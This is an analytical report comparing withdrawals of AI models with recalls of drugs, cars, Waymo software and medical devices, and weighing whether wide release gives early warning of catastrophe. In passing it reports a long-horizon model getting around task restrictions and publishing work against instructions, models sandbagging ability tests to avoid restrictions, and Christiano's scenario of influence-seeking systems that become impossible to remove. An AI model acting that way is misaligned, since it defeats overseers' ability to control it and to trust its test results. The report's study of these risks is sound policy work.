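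O'Brien and colleagues warn that an abrupt shutdown could cause deaths in some industries. Fable 5 was probably too new for many critical services to rely on it alone. Withdrawing ChatGPT's main model would be far riskier. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and a shutdown without a replacement would interrupt some people during a crisis. A replacement with a colder manner could also upset people, although that may be better than leaving them with a model that encourages delusions.

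Advance notice reduces this harm but keeps the flawed model in use for longer. The hypothetical model with a billion interactions a day and one failure in a million fails about 42 times an hour, so giving everyone six hours' notice would allow about 250 more failures. If the provider instead cut off the public at once and gave six hours' notice only to hospitals, crisis lines and similar services that make up 1 percent of its traffic, it would expect two or three more failures.

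To keep only certain customers online, the provider has to know in advance who they are, including those that reach the model through a cloud company. Keeping even a few customers online can be unsafe when attackers are exploiting the flaw. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping its approved customers online but cuts them off too, because the attackers could break into their accounts.

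## How AI withdrawal compares with recalls of drugs, vehicles and medical devices

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the government's order. A company that makes drugs, cars or medical devices usually needs months or years to get a dangerous product out of use, because it has to reach items people already have. But these industries have rules that AI mostly lacks about what counts as a defect, whom the maker must tell, and how soon.

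Each case below has the same four stages: the first evidence of harm, recognition by the maker, the decision or order to act, and completion, when the defect no longer reaches users. The word "recall" covers several actions. Withdrawing a drug ends its sale, but in most vehicle recalls the owner keeps the car and gets a free repair.

### How long drug withdrawals take

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) traced medicines that companies or regulators withdrew because of side effects, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For each medicine, the study looked for the year someone first reported the side effect and the year any country first withdrew the medicine.

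| Median time | All 462 medicines | Those launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the first two rows do not add up to the third.)

First reports came sooner for newer drugs. But among drugs launched after 1960, the wait between the first report and the withdrawal did not consistently shorten, and drugs with quick first reports did not get quicker action. Some of the improvement in the table may also come from how the study selected drugs. It could include a drug launched in 2005 only if the drug was withdrawn by 2014, so the delays had to be short.

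Some of the six years is useful, because one doctor's report seldom proves that a drug caused the harm. In 71 percent of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was still case reports. That share fell from 85 percent for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35 percent for those launched between 2000 and 2008, so regulators and companies now more often have stronger studies.

Withdrawal in one country also left many drugs on sale elsewhere. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* found that some withdrawn drugs stayed on governments' lists of essential medicines. The provider of a hosted model can avoid this kind of residual exposure by switching the model off everywhere at once.

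### Rofecoxib, 1999 to 2004

Rofecoxib was an arthritis painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx. The early dates in this table come from *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* and *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*.

| Date | Evidence or decision |
|---|---|
| 20 May 1999 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves rofecoxib |
| November 2000 | A journal publishes Merck's VIGOR trial of 8,076 patients, in which rofecoxib users had more heart attacks than users of an older painkiller, naproxen |
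| February 2001 | The FDA prepares two reports on possible harm to the heart and blood vessels |
| April 2002 | The drug's label gains a warning about the VIGOR results |
| September 2004 | Another Merck trial, APPROVe, finds more heart attacks and strokes among rofecoxib users than among people taking a placebo, and Merck withdraws the drug worldwide |

The withdrawal of rofecoxib came nearly four years after the VIGOR trial's results appeared. The trial had no placebo group, so the paper could argue that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib did no harm. Outside scientists urged the FDA to demand a further safety trial, but the agency asked only for precautions on the label.

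Reports from doctors and patients gave little early warning that the painkiller rofecoxib could cause heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reconstructed what the World Health Organization's database of side effects contained at each date. The first report of a heart attack in someone taking rofecoxib arrived in late 2003. Reports only crossed the usual statistical threshold for a warning in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market or about to be, and they surged again in 2006 and 2008. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. AI providers have much the same problem when they try to find delusions caused by a chatbot among a billion users.

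Estimates of the harm from rofecoxib vary widely. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that more than 80 million people took the drug and that the APPROVe trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Multiplying these figures gives the paper's possible total of 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. This is probably too high, because trial patients took the drug daily for up to three years and many of the 80 million took it only briefly.

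The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues made a separate estimate for the United States. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports it as up to 120,000 cases, including 40,000 to 60,000 deaths, while Graham's own paper gives 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. About 20 million Americans took the drug, so the paper's range is four to seven cases per 1,000 users. At the same rate, the worldwide total would be about 350,000 to 560,000 cases.

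### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2002 an engineer at General Motors (GM) approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could turn the key while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM's engineers saw the fault in 2004, around the launch of the Chevrolet Cobalt. The company rejected proposed repairs in 2005 and sent dealers a bulletin instead.

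General Motors did not recall the first cars with faulty ignition switches until February 2014, and the recall eventually grew to about 2.6 million cars. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM's internal investigation found that its engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience because they had not connected it with the airbags. They had the reports for years but misjudged their meaning, much as OpenAI misjudged its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

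In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. GM's investigators later noticed that newer cars had fewer airbag failures but could not explain why, because the records showed no change to the part. When an AI product changes versions but keeps its name, it is similarly hard to work out when a flaw began.

### How many recalled cars get repaired

After a vehicle maker identifies a defect, it still has to persuade millions of owners to visit a dealer. US rules require the maker to write to owners within 60 days of reporting the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that about 15 months into a repair programme, owners had brought in 61 percent of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled between 2010 and 2022. The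 rate was highest for vehicles recalled in 2022, at 69 percent.

Delay lowers the share of recalled vehicles that get repaired. When the maker had a repair ready within 60 days, about 80 percent of vehicles were repaired, compared with roughly 50 percent when owners had to wait more than a year. A vehicle's age matters even more, since older cars change hands and seldom go back to a dealer. In recalls where every vehicle was at most three years old, 84 percent were repaired.

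More recently, the company Recall Masters found that 50.3 percent of the vehicles recalled in 2025 had been repaired by February 2026, according to Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds*. Some of those recalls were only weeks old at the time. Recalls have no closing date, according to NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*, so the share of vehicles repaired keeps rising slowly for years.

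Applications that pin a flawed version of an AI model resemble privately owned cars under recall. The provider can announce a better version, but each application's owner has to switch to it, just as each car's owner has to bring the car in for repair.

### Waymo's software recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a closer comparison with hosted AI. It owns every car, so it has no outside owners to notify, and it knows which software each car runs and can update them all remotely. American law still requires it to file a recall report when it finds a safety defect in its driving software, and NHTSA publishes those reports.

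The table draws on three of them, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 (2025), 26E026 (2026) and 26E035 (2026). The last row comes from *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Flaw | First known event | First restriction or fix | Recall | Fix on every car |
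|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | 5 November | Decided 2 December | 17 November |
| Entering flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | The same day | Decided 24 April | Still in development when Waymo filed the report |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | About 20 April | Decided 8 June | 29 June |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Mid-November | Filed 19 November | None by 30 November |

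Where Waymo had a software fix, the fix reached every car 56 days after the first known event in the school bus case and 79 days after it in the construction zone case. Ordinary carmakers reach about three fifths of vehicles in 15 months. Waymo can restrict its cars even faster. On the day one car drove into a flooded road, Waymo stopped the whole fleet from using similar roads in bad weather.

Waymo still took weeks to recognize the problem in the school bus case. A software release that reached most of its fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software determined that they were blocking the bus. Waymo's monitoring caught an example on 22 September, but its engineers identified the cause only in October, after these incidents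 had become more frequent.

The Austin school district had also documented 19 violations, which a NHTSA official asked Waymo about in an email of 24 November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Few AI flaws leave such visible evidence for outsiders to count.

The fixes did not clearly work. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school bus update had failed, since most of the violations it knew of came after Waymo said the update was in place. After the June fix for construction zones, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, and California then barred them from its freeways. A software recall can reach every Waymo car without fixing the fault. AI providers face the same risk, because changing a prompt or retraining a model may stop the specific failures that users complained about but leave the underlying weakness.

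The school bus recall also came two weeks after the repair was complete. When a company updates software remotely, the legal recall can be a public record of a problem it has already fixed. That record is still useful because it can include details that a changelog leaves out. Waymo's report gives the date of the faulty release, the first known event, the number of cars and the dates of the fix. OpenAI's changelog entry for the September 2026 image bug does not include the date the bug began.

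### Medical devices and the Philips breathing machines

The FDA sorts medical device recalls into three classes. Class I covers products with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that are unlikely to cause serious harm, and Class III covers products unlikely to harm anyone. The company usually starts the recall and the FDA assigns the class afterwards, but the FDA can order a recall when a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. A recall can involve correcting the device, such as with a software update or a new warning, or removing it.

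In June 2021 the Dutch company Philips recalled more than five million breathing machines, including ventilators and devices for sleep apnoea, because the foam that muffled their noise could break down and users might inhale particles or chemicals from it. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. Its inspectors later found emails showing that Philips had learned the foam was breaking down around October 2015, more than five years before the recall.

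Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to the foam. Within the next three years, the FDA received more than 116,000, including 561 that mentioned a death. The foam cannot have become thousands of times more dangerous in 2021, so most of the increase must have come from publicity. The reports do not prove that the foam caused the deaths, and the machines were not necessarily safe just because there were few reports before the publicity.

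Many patients still did not know about the Philips recall nine months after it began, so in March 2022 the FDA ordered the company to notify patients properly. Repairs and replacements took more than two years.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Two studies have examined recalls of medical devices that contain AI, most of which help doctors interpret scans.

| | Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* |
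|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after approval |
| Link with clinical testing | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

Lee and colleagues found that recalls within the first year were about twice as common for AI devices as for all devices cleared the same way. Nearly all AI devices use that route, which lets a company sell a product similar to an existing one without first testing it on people. By August 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, and only three had been tested for their effect on patients' health, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The early recalls therefore suggest that ordinary use is exposing faults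 that more testing might have caught.

Neither study establishes that AI caused the recalls. In the data of Ren and colleagues, 12 percent of devices that combined software with hardware were recalled, compared with 2 percent of software-only devices. Some of the faults in the other study were physical or chemical hazards. The link between recalls and clinical testing is also weaker than it appears in the table, because Ren and colleagues found only a modest association after adjusting for other device features. Problems with how people used a device were linked to roughly three times the risk of recall, but the plausible range ran from no increase to more than tenfold.

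Software did not make these recalls quick to close. In November 2024, 108 of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. A recall can stay open because the FDA has yet to confirm the work, so some of these devices may already have been safe. The count also leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, which may have been the fastest repairs.

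### The cases side by side

| Case | First evidence | Recognition | Decision or order | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | November 2000 | September 2004 | 30 September 2004 | Sales stopped at once |
| GM ignition switch | 2004 | Late 2013 | January 2014 | Years of repairs, with some cars never fixed |
| Philips breathing machines | 2015 | April 2021 | June 2021 | More than two years |
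| Waymo in construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 20 April | 8 June | 29 June, but similar events from October |
| GPT-4o's flattery (hosted) | April 2025 | 27 April | 28 April | 29 April, with a milder form left in place |
| ChatGPT in long conversations (hosted) | March 2025 or earlier | August 2025 | August 2025 | Still incomplete |
| Claude Fable 5's jailbreak (hosted) | June 2026 | Severity disputed | 12 June, 5:21 pm | The same day, about 10 pm |
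| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (open-weight) | December 2023 | Unclear | Removed August 2024 | Impossible, since saved copies still work |

Hosted models have their largest advantage in the last column. Once OpenAI or Anthropic decided to remove a version, it was gone within about a day, which no maker of physical products can match. Open-weight models are harder to recall than cars, because a carmaker can find most owners through registration records, whereas nobody has a list of the people who saved Stable Diffusion.

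AI companies have no such advantage in recognising harm. OpenAI recognised the flattery in three days but took about five months to accept the harm from long conversations. If a 2020 finding by one of its researchers counts as the first evidence, OpenAI took about as long as Philips. In all the slow cases the harm looked like something ordinary, such as a stalled engine, a heart attack in an older patient, or a lonely person talking to a chatbot at night.

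The table probably exaggerates the contrast between AI and other products, because rofecoxib, the GM switch and the Philips machines are famous for their delayed recalls. An AI flaw that a company has known about for five years but nobody has exposed would not appear in the table.

### What AI recalls lack

A recall of a car or a breathing machine starts from a definition of the defect and a list of the affected units. Waymo's reports, for example, list the software release and the number of vehicles. For most AI harms, no regulator has defined the defect. "Sycophancy" and "AI psychosis" have no agreed threshold, so two companies could study the same conversations and disagree about whether they have anything to report. AI also has no equivalent of the FDA's three recall classes, and Anthropic's draft severity scale covers only jailbreaks.

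A chatbot company often has its users' email addresses and could write to them in minutes, but it usually cannot tell which of them got a bad answer. A business customer may know even less. A carmaker writes to every owner of an affected model, so it doesn't need to know whose brakes have failed. An AI provider could also write to every user, but telling a billion people that some answers last week may have been wrong would help few of them. Warning everyone who asked about a particular medicine would be far more useful, but the provider would have to search private conversations to find them.

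None of the three sets of AI reporting rules below requires a developer to tell affected users about a flaw.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Three sets of rules require, or will soon require, developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to a government.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In use by companies that signed it |
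| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred | learns that its model was involved |

Under the Californian law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reports due within 24 hours go to the appropriate police or safety agency. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's deadline is shorter than California's. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, explain when New York's deadline starts to run, but they describe the law before its final amendments. The amendments aligned much of the law with California's and gave the state's financial regulator power to write detailed rules, according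 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The EU code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the EU's AI Act, which sets no deadline in days for these models.

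California's law sets a high threshold for a "critical safety incident": theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury; a loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarised a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. GPT-5.6 Sol's deletion of users' files, Grok's sexualised images and the image bug would probably not have qualified. The EU code is broader and could cover deleted databases or serious harm to a user's mental health.

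California's law also covers few companies, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed that level, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

### The deadlines and a five-day flaw

OpenAI began rolling out a version of GPT-4o that flattered users on 24 April 2025, recognised the problem on 27 April and finished the rollback on 29 April. None of these rules applied then, and the flattery would not have met California's threshold. But we can use the dates to test the deadlines if we assume that a more dangerous flaw would follow the same timetable.

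| Rule | Report due | Compared with the end of the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | 28 April | A day before |
| EU code, critical infrastructure | 29 April | The same day |
| RAISE Act | 30 April | A day after |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 2 May | 3 days after |
| EU code, death | 7 May | 8 days after |
| SB 53, all other incidents | 12 May | 13 days after |
| EU code, serious harm to health | 12 May | 13 days after |

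Only the 24-hour report would certainly have reached an authority while users still had the flawed model. Even that report would have arrived on the fifth day, after most of the exposure.

A regulator could still use a late report to ask whether the restored version has the same weakness, as GPT-4o's did, or to warn other developers who train their models in a similar way. In California, users are unlikely to learn much from incident reports, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The state will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Both California and New York also let members of the public report incidents, which could bring in cases that a developer has not recognised.

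All of these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or decides that it has happened, so a company may spend five months arguing over whether a flaw exists without missing one. Vehicle law has a similar weakness, since a carmaker must report a defect within five working days of determining that it affects safety. But the regulator can argue that the carmaker should have decided sooner. GM paid a $35 million fine in 2014 for reporting its ignition switch defect too late. The fine was possible because GM's own documents revealed what its engineers had known. An AI regulator would need similar access to internal complaints and test results.

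### Who can order a withdrawal

NHTSA can order a vehicle recall and the FDA can order the recall of a dangerous device, although most companies act before being ordered to. No American law gives an agency similar power over AI models in general, which is one reason the government used export controls against Fable 5. California's SB 53 concerns disclosure. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2025 draft of the bill did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, unlike SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

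Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

The procedure is poorly suited to emergencies. The Commission can evaluate the model first, and its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers its own remedies. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. Article 93 sets no timetable for these steps. The Commission's investigation of Grok, under a different law, was still open after ten months. A provider that cooperates could withdraw a hosted model long before the formal steps were over, so the Commission's power matters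 most when a provider refuses. That power would do little about an open-weight model, because the developer can take down its own page but cannot recall the copies.

### Where the comparison fails

Every car in Waymo's construction zone recall had the defect, but it appeared only near construction zones. Waymo could therefore keep its cars on city streets while it worked on freeway driving. A language model's flaws similarly depend on the request. But blocking only the risky requests is much harder than keeping cars off freeways, because the same question about a lethal dose may come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger.

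Suppose a model handles a billion interactions a day, 1 percent of them about health, and gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 health interactions. That makes 100 failures a day. The provider could withdraw the whole model or use a filter that blocks 90 percent of health questions and, by mistake, 1 percent of everything else.

| | Failures prevented a day | Interactions lost a day | Interactions lost per failure prevented |
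|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | 100 | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Filter health questions | 90 | 18.9 million | 210,000 |

The filter prevents nearly as much harm as withdrawing the model, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But it still leaves ten failures a day. If each one could kill somebody, the provider might still have to withdraw the model, at least until it had a better filter.

Drug regulators can allow a drug for some uses and patients but not others, because doctors prescribe it. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects and left the market in many countries in the early 1960s. In 1998 the FDA approved it for the first time, to treat a complication of leprosy, with strict controls on who could take it. A general-purpose chatbot has no prescriber and no list of approved uses. The same version writes software, drafts letters and talks to people in crisis, so a regulator who withdrew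 it because of one use would also withdraw it for the others.

Removing a product also removes its benefits, and medicine offers the most useful precedent for weighing that loss. Philips told people who depended on its ventilators not to stop using them without talking to a doctor, because losing the machine could be more dangerous than the defective foam inside it. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, some passengers are less safe in the human-driven cars they now take instead. Regulators can make such comparisons for a ventilator or a taxi because they know what it is for and what people would use in its place, but nobody has measured either for a model with a billion users.

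## Whether wide release gives useful warning of catastrophe

Some AI developers argue for releasing models widely because real use exposes flaws that tests miss, so society can learn from small failures in time to prevent large ones. Similarly, some side effects of a drug are discovered only after it goes on sale, because trials are too small to reveal them. The opposing argument is that wide release also makes more institutions depend on the same model, so a severe failure would do far more damage.

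### How wide use brings failures forward

If each interaction fails with probability p, the first failure comes after 1/p interactions on average. Dividing by the number of interactions a day gives the wait in days:

expected wait for the first failure = 1 / (interactions per day × failure rate)

The actual wait is longer than this average 37 percent of the time, and more than three times as long 5 percent of the time.

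Suppose a flaw causes a mild failure once in a million interactions and a severe one once in ten billion. The provider recognises the flaw after 1,000 mild failures and removes it two days later.

| | Wide release | Limited release |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions a day | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Average wait for the first mild failure | 86 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| Average wait for the first severe failure | 10 days | 2.7 years |
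| Mild failures before the first severe one, on average | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Recognition time | 1 day | 100 days |
| Chance of a severe failure before recognition | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a severe failure before removal | 26% | 10% |

In both cases, a mild failure almost certainly comes before a catastrophe. With wide release, the provider reaches 1,000 mild failures much sooner, which matters if the provider replaces its models often.

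Wide release brings warnings sooner, but it brings the severe failure forward by the same factor, so it does not increase the number of warnings that come first. It also makes the time spent responding more dangerous, because two days of wide use add 2 billion interactions, compared with 20 million in the limited release.

Poor reporting can remove the benefit of early warning altogether. If 50,000 mild failures happen before the provider recognises the flaw, five severe ones will also have happened, on average.

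### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI releases increasingly capable models and tries to learn from how people use each one, a policy it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this policy on a view of how AI progresses. The company used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. If progress works like that, developers can only rehearse for the jump and should treat current models with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially held back GPT-2.

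OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It argues that gradual release also gives society time to adapt. But it accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems", and says it may limit some future models to trusted users or release only tools the AI has developed.

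According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued that the statement tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard would let most rare flaws through, because they leave little evidence before release.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes got around restrictions that blocked its task, a behaviour OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because each step can seem acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and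 OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that real use reveals flaws that tests miss, but it is weak evidence for wide release, because a small, closely watched trial was enough to reveal them. Even that trial had effects OpenAI could not reverse. The model published one piece of its work on a public website against its instructions, and other people had already used the method by the time OpenAI withdrew it.

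### Evidence that arrives after release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that some harms appear only in use. It cites a study of models trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. In another study, models with strong test scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

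Because such evidence arrives slowly, governments face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". They may adopt rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. Wide release can shorten the wait, but Bengio and colleagues also find that flaws are hard to fix after release, because repairs disrupt the services that depend on the model. They think current measures for correcting released models have limited effect. Developers also keep much of their evidence private, so a government may not find out what a company has learned from its users.

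### Christiano's account of correlated failure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes how society could see many small failures and still be unprepared for a catastrophe. The danger is a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. The account has seven steps:

1. Developers search through many possible behaviours and keep those that score well in training. Some of the resulting systems may tend to expand their own influence. These would score well too, because good performance earns a system more authority.
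2. At first, such systems gain influence by doing useful work and appearing harmless. Companies and governments come to rely on them.
3. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might take its investors' money and disappear, for example. People understand the danger in general but cannot tell how large it is, and preventing it would be expensive.
4. Engineers fix the small failures. If they do this well, there may never be a medium-sized failure that persuades society to pay for stronger protection.
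5. Dependence grows until society could not recover if many systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to behave well.
6. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts some systems in conditions unlike those of their training, and they fail. This disturbs other systems, which fail in turn, and frightened people add mistakes of their own.
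7. Afterwards, the influence-seeking systems are still running and are too sophisticated for people to remove.

The fourth step challenges iterative deployment most directly. OpenAI treats each failure it fixes as progress, but in this scenario the fixes also remove the evidence that would have justified more expensive precautions.

Christiano offers an argument rather than data, and says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason for hope is that training changes models gradually, so influence-seeking might first appear in a system too crude to benefit from it. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai objected that AI could cause disaster in so many ways that no single story is likely to cover most of the risk.

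A chain of failures could also happen without influence-seeking if many systems share an ordinary flaw. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to all of these applications. They add that agents built on the same model may fail together, although there is little evidence of this so far from real use.

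### The same failure rate with and without a shared trigger

Suppose 6,000 hospitals use the same AI agent to order supplies, and each hospital's copy takes 1,000 actions a day. Over 200 days the copies take 1.2 billion actions and fail 6,000 times, or once in 200,000 actions. A failure stops a hospital's ordering until the provider's engineers restore it, which takes at least a day. The engineers can restore 100 hospitals a day.

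In one version of the example, the failures are independent. In the other, the agent works perfectly until day 200, when a national drug catalogue changes its format and every copy fails.

| | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | After 48 minutes, on average | Day 200 |
| Failures on the worst day | About 45 | 6,000 |
| Total failures if nobody fixes the flaw | 6,000 | 6,000 |
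| Total days without ordering, across all hospitals | 6,000 | 183,000 |
| Total failures if the provider fixes the flaw five days after the 50th failure | About 200 | 6,000 |

If failures are independent, wide release works as OpenAI hopes. The provider sees 50 failures in less than two days and can prevent nearly all the rest. A hospital whose agent fails can also borrow supplies from a neighbour.

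With a shared trigger, 200 days of wide use give no warning. The waiting-time formula would still predict a first failure after 48 minutes, because it assumes failures are independent. The hospitals also lose about 30 times as many days of ordering, since most wait weeks for an engineer.

A small trial would have missed this flaw too, because the catalogue had not yet changed. But if only 60 hospitals had been using the agent on day 200, only 60 would have failed. Spreading the hospitals across several companies' models would also have limited the failures, unless those models shared the error.

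When Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn, every application that relied on it lost access on the same evening.

### Where the two arguments disagree

Mild failures give warning of severe ones only if they share a cause. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 may have been a useful warning, because a model that agrees too readily can also confirm a user's delusions. But a good record would mean little if a system behaved well only while people could correct it. Bengio and colleagues describe some experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

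The arguments also differ on whether failures are independent, which matters for safeguards as well as models. OpenAI uses several layers of protection, so that all of them would have to fail before anyone came to harm. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that this works only to the extent that the layers fail under different conditions. Several layers give no more protection than one against a trick that defeats them all.

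To be useful, a warning also has to lead to a repair before the next model comes out. OpenAI took about five months to acknowledge the harm from long conversations with ChatGPT. At the pace of its updates in 2026, it could release two or three more models in that time, each perhaps with the same weakness.

Society can learn from failures only if it can recover from them. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has begun to spread. Even a hosted model can be hard to remove if people depend on it. On the AXRP podcast (2021), Christiano argued that once people have handed enough work to AI systems, they will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the systems would be powerful enough to stop them.

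### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner suggests making better use of the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. This period, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, begins when researchers can clearly see that AI will soon have the ability and ends when anyone can get a model that has it.

The first model with a new ability may need an enormous computing cluster, but a gaming computer can often run an equally good one only a couple of years later. A government might therefore control who has the most advanced model at any given time, but it has little hope of keeping a particular ability rare forever. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

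During the buffer, governments and companies could strengthen the computer systems of power and water suppliers, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying open-weight releases or by testing for dangerous abilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for adaptation on the grounds that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more companies develop it.

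The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly measures the buffer. Estimates of this lag come from Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and from Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 10 months |
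| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

The two organisations use different tests, so the table does not show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI warned that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the lag were six to seven months, open-weight models would have matched that jump in October or November.

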